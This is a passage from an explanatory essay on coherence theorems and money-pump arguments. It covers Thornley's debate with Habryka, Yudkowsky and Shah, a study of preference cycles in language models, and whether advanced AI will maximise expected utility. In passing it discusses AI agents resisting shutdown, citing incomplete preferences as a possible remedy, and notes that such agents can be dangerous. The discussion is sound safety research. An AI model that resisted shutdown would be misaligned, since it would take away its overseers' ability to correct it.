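In both examples, her preferences allow her to make both trades but don't force her to. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down, which would avoid the loss. Under this policy, she keeps the album after she gives up the egg, and she keeps her Mars ticket when someone offers her the 10% chance.

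He proves that this policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict how she would respond to them. Suppose she can take A now, or wait and choose between B and C. She will wait only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so she would not have waited.

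Wentworth had suggested the simpler rule of trading only for something one strictly prefers, which blocks Chang's money pump. But suppose someone offers an agent the album for her egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. Under Wentworth's rule she refuses the album, so she never gets the dollar.

Thornley later had to amend his policy. Suppose a woman holds a ticket that pays $200 or nothing on a coin toss. She turns down an offer of $50 for it, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers her $49 for the worthless ticket. Under the original policy, she would have to refuse, because $49 is less than the $50 she turned down. Under the amended policy, an option she has turned down no longer counts once some uncertainty has been resolved.

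A commenter on EJT's post, evidently Gustafsson since he cites *Money-Pump Arguments* as his own book, objected that this is a form of resolute choice, which the book criticises. When the woman has the album and can swap it for the egg minus a dollar, she can no longer get the egg alone, and he asked why that egg should still matter to her. He added that she could avoid the money pump just as well by having complete preferences, so the money pump gives her no particular reason to adopt the policy.

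This is like Elga's complaint about Sally, but here the agent gives up less by following the plan. The woman with the album never has to do anything she would rather not do, whereas a resolute woman in Yudkowsky's switch example has to leave the switch alone when she would rather move it. Thornley also answered that Gustafsson was discussing what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. If an advanced agent can avoid the loss either by completing its preferences or by following a policy, the money pump gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

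Others doubted that an observer could ever distinguish an agent that sticks to its past choices from one with complete preferences. Thornley agreed that such an agent would eventually have to act as if its preferences were complete, but only after it had turned down a wide enough range of options. Until then, an observer could detect a gap in its preferences. Suppose the woman chooses the egg over the album and then accepts a free swap for the album, so she strictly prefers neither. If she then refuses to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, she isn't indifferent between them either.

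### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with the post and thought its title was "straightforwardly wrong". By his definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent that follows certain principles will have a certain property, and there are many such results. He compared Thornley to someone who claims that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Arrow's theorem shows that no way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and it is still an impossibility theorem about voting even if one disputes the conditions.

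This is fair as a complaint about the title. *There are no coherence theorems* is an odd name for a post that lists several famous ones, and other writers use the term as Habryka does. For example, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems "coherence theorems" while noting that they assume axioms about preferences. Thornley replied that people can define the term however they like. On Habryka's definition the theorems exist, but they don't support the first line of the argument. Habryka's analogy to Arrow's theorem may even help Thornley because, as another commenter pointed out, that theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable. Anyone who used it to predict that all elections must be badly flawed would have to check whether its conditions held.

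Habryka also doubted that anyone had made such a strong claim, because an extremely powerful AI could satisfy all the axioms except in one trivial matter that never comes up. Thornley said he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least *some* possible situation. An agent with gaps that follows his policy is a counterexample even to that claim.

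Habryka found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Thornley answered that he was working on one. Others suggested a system that leaves some options uncompared because comparing them would take too much computation, one that learns human values along with their gaps, and one that does nothing whenever a situation is unlike its training. These suggestions are plausible, but none is a working system.

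Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. If an agent's preferences run in a circle, he said, he would charge it a penny for each trade. If it can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helps him make money, and he doesn't expect the agent to object. He wrote that this argument, together with the complete class theorem, shows that at least one coherence theorem exists. Thornley replied that the agent can object by following the policy Thornley had proposed. Yudkowsky compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which escapes the theorem only because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of something powerful. Thornley said that a rock is better described as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. He offered as a real counterexample an arbitrarily powerful agent with one gap in its preferences.

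Yudkowsky also pointed out that an agent that turns down free money is pursuing a dominated strategy. But a woman who can't compare an apple with a banana could still accept a banana and $10,000 for her apple. She may have a range of amounts within which she won't commit to a preference, like the woman with separate buying and selling prices.

In a comment on Thornley's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a theorem about an agent that would pay a definite sum, possibly negative, to move from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves that ends where it began loses the agent money, and the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to return from world 3 to world 1. Shah noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it rules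 out only circular preferences and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility.

They also agreed that, by the complete class theorem, an agent *with complete and transitive preferences* is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Shah thought that people who describe a theorem in English always leave out some of its conditions, and that leaving out completeness and transitivity was harmless. He would prefer writers to say openly that they are assuming an AI will have goals, because coherence theorems alone can't show that it will.

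Even the statement they agreed on doesn't show that all of an agent's preferences fit expected-utility theory. The cautious farmer ranks policies by the average harvest they guarantee, so her preferences are complete and transitive, and the policy she chooses is undominated. She is indifferent between always planting apples and always planting carrots, because either might yield nothing, but she prefers a random mixture to both. No expected-utility maximiser has these preferences, because a maximiser values a mixture of two equally good options exactly as much as either one. The theorem implies that some probabilities fit the one policy the farmer picks, but those probabilities don't fit her other preferences.

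In a 2024 LessWrong discussion, Thornley disputed Shah's claim that the omission was harmless. He argued that whether advanced agents will have complete and transitive preferences is a large part of what the argument was meant to establish, so it can't be left as an unstated condition. He also thought the mistake had led AI safety researchers to neglect the idea of training agents to have incomplete preferences, which he considers a promising way to get the agents to let people shut them down. His logical point seems right, but whether training would reliably produce such preferences has to be tested experimentally.

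### When the offers are a surprise

Thornley's defence assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming. Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, but has a preferential gap between apples and cherries. Given a choice between an apple and a cherry, she takes the cherry. She then pays a cent to swap it for a banana and another to swap the banana for an apple. She ends up with the apple she could have had at the start, but two cents poorer. If she had known about the trades in advance, she would have foreseen this and taken the apple first.

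Thornley conceded that he had become less confident about assuming such foresight when predicting what AI systems will do. He wrote that there may be reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences after all. The commenter who raised this case also noticed that, even with foresight, the woman would pay a penny for the apple at the start to avoid the later offers, which looks like paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call that irrational, though it isn't a dominated strategy.

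He did not make the same concession about completeness, because surprises can hurt agents with complete preferences too. Such an agent might turn down $10 because it expects a choice between $9 and $11, and then find that the choice is between $9 and $8. It ends up with $9 because it was wrong about the offers, not because of its preferences.

In the 2024 discussion, a critic raised a harder case, in which the agent knows that chance will decide which offers it gets. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two choices the woman gets. On heads, she can have the egg, or the album plus $1. On tails, she can have the album, or the egg plus $1. Her gap allows her to take the egg on heads and the album on tails, which gives her an even chance of each. But the opposite choices would have given her the same even chance and an extra dollar.

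Thornley replies to cases like this that chance can also leave agents with complete preferences worse off. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because the woman's plan is worse before the coin lands. She can avoid it without closing her gap if she plans for both outcomes together. For example, she could always take the egg, or always take the option with the dollar. But every plan she can sensibly adopt is one that some utility function would recommend. Always taking the egg suits someone who values it well above the album, and always taking the dollar suits someone who values the two about equally. Only the bad plan fits no utility function, because the egg would have to be worth at least a dollar more than the album and the album at least a dollar more than the egg.

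A commenter on the original post had already made a similar conjecture, that an agent with gaps behaves as if it picks a utility function at random before a game and then plays by it. Thornley thought this roughly matched a theorem that others had proved. The old argument can perhaps be partly rescued, then, because an agent with gaps that plans well may act like an expected-utility maximiser within any one plan, though it could value the album differently in its next plan if it hadn't foreseen both.

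### What language models prefer

Researchers can also ask existing systems what they prefer. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked each model which outcome it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order, so that they wouldn't mistake a habit of answering "A" for a preference.

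They then drew random groups of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% if each preference were decided by a coin toss. Larger models were also more decisive and more consistent when the wording changed, which the researchers read as a sign of emerging completeness.

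To turn the answers into utilities, they gave each outcome an average utility and a spread around it. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where μ is the average, σ is the spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are, by the researchers' standard.

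But the test is poorly suited to finding gaps, because it doesn't let the model answer that it can't compare two outcomes. If the model can't compare the egg and the album, it may choose each half the time, exactly as it would if it were indifferent. Thornley's test would be to add a dollar to the egg and ask again, but the formula could still hide the gap. If the egg and the album have the same average and each has a spread of $100, the extra dollar raises the probability of choosing the egg only from 50% to about 50.3%, so the formula can treat the gap as noise in a complete ranking.

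*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a similar objection to the human judgments that developers use to train AI systems. Those judgments usually come from people who had to pick one of two answers. If neither answer is better, a perfectly rational person may look inconsistent merely because they had to choose.

This criticism doesn't affect the finding about cycles, which concerns the order of the preferences that models do express. But the finding covers only models available in early 2025, and it is based on their answers to questions, which may differ from how they act.

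The study also measures preferences between outcomes, not whether a model's probabilities are consistent. A model with no preference cycles could still assign 75% to rain and 30% to no rain, and a model could have cyclic preferences even if its forecasts were flawless. Researchers who look for Dutch books against language models are testing their probabilities. A test of Cox's conditions would differ from a Dutch book test, because the 75% and the 30% could still be probabilities on another scale if the model assigned 30% to the denial of every claim it rated at 75%.

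### Would an advanced system avoid dominated strategies?

The second line of the argument is that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies. Whether a strategy is dominated depends on what the agent cares about, so this claim is less obvious than it may seem. Suppose an agent pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It has wasted its money if it cares only about flavours and money, but it may have got exactly what it wanted if it cares about the sequence of trades. Thornley argued, in reply to people who wanted to judge agents purely by their behaviour, that we can't use the argument to predict anything until we say what the agent's preferences are about.

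*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if the agent's preferences can be about anything, including the whole history of its actions. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility would then be true of any agent and useless for prediction. It becomes informative only if the agent cares about something in particular, such as money or energy, which needs separate evidence.

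It is also unclear what would make an advanced system remove its weaknesses. One commenter on the EJT post asked who is going to run a money pump on a superintelligence. Circular preferences can be wasteful even if nobody exploits them. In an example from another discussion of the post, an agent with circular preferences about which of three foods in a room to be near might walk between them forever. That is a good reason to expect few circular preferences. But gaps in preferences waste nothing by themselves, and an agent that would have to think a hundred times longer to compare everything might sensibly leave some options uncompared. If it closed the gaps arbitrarily to save time, it might create the cycles it should avoid.

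*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Adam Bales for the view that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and only limited benefits. It also reports that Sami Petersen has developed a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* goes further and rejects the idea of a superintelligence with a coherent ranking of good and bad, which it traces to Socrates and Plato. It argues, in part, that an agent can't rank something by its effects before knowing what those effects might be. A defender of expected utility would reply that the agent can assign probabilities to the possible effects, though it may not be able to list them all.

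A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments give some reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals consistently. She allows that an incoherent agent may never meet the situations in which it would lose out. On this view, agents are under pressure to become coherent, and how far they move in that direction depends on how often they meet such situations and how much they lose.

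Real systems would at best come close to avoiding waste. Wentworth wrote in the 2024 discussion that he knew of no theorems about approximate coherence, and a commenter sketched one: if no available policy beats the agent's by more than a given amount in every possible world, then for some probabilities the agent's policy comes within that amount of the highest expected utility. Suppose the farmer leaves her field empty a tenth of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. She averages 4.5 apples on a normal farm and 2.25 on a weird one. The most she could add on both farms at once is a third of an apple. If the farm has a 1/3 chance of being normal and a 2/3 chance of being weird, her expected harvest is exactly a third of an apple below the best possible.

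This sketch makes the premise more realistic, but it still starts with a utility function, so it gives no reason to think that an agent with gaps will close them as it becomes less wasteful. Thornley warned against taking much comfort from this. Ordinary training might produce expected-utility maximisers for reasons unrelated to these theorems, and agents that don't maximise expected utility can still be dangerous.
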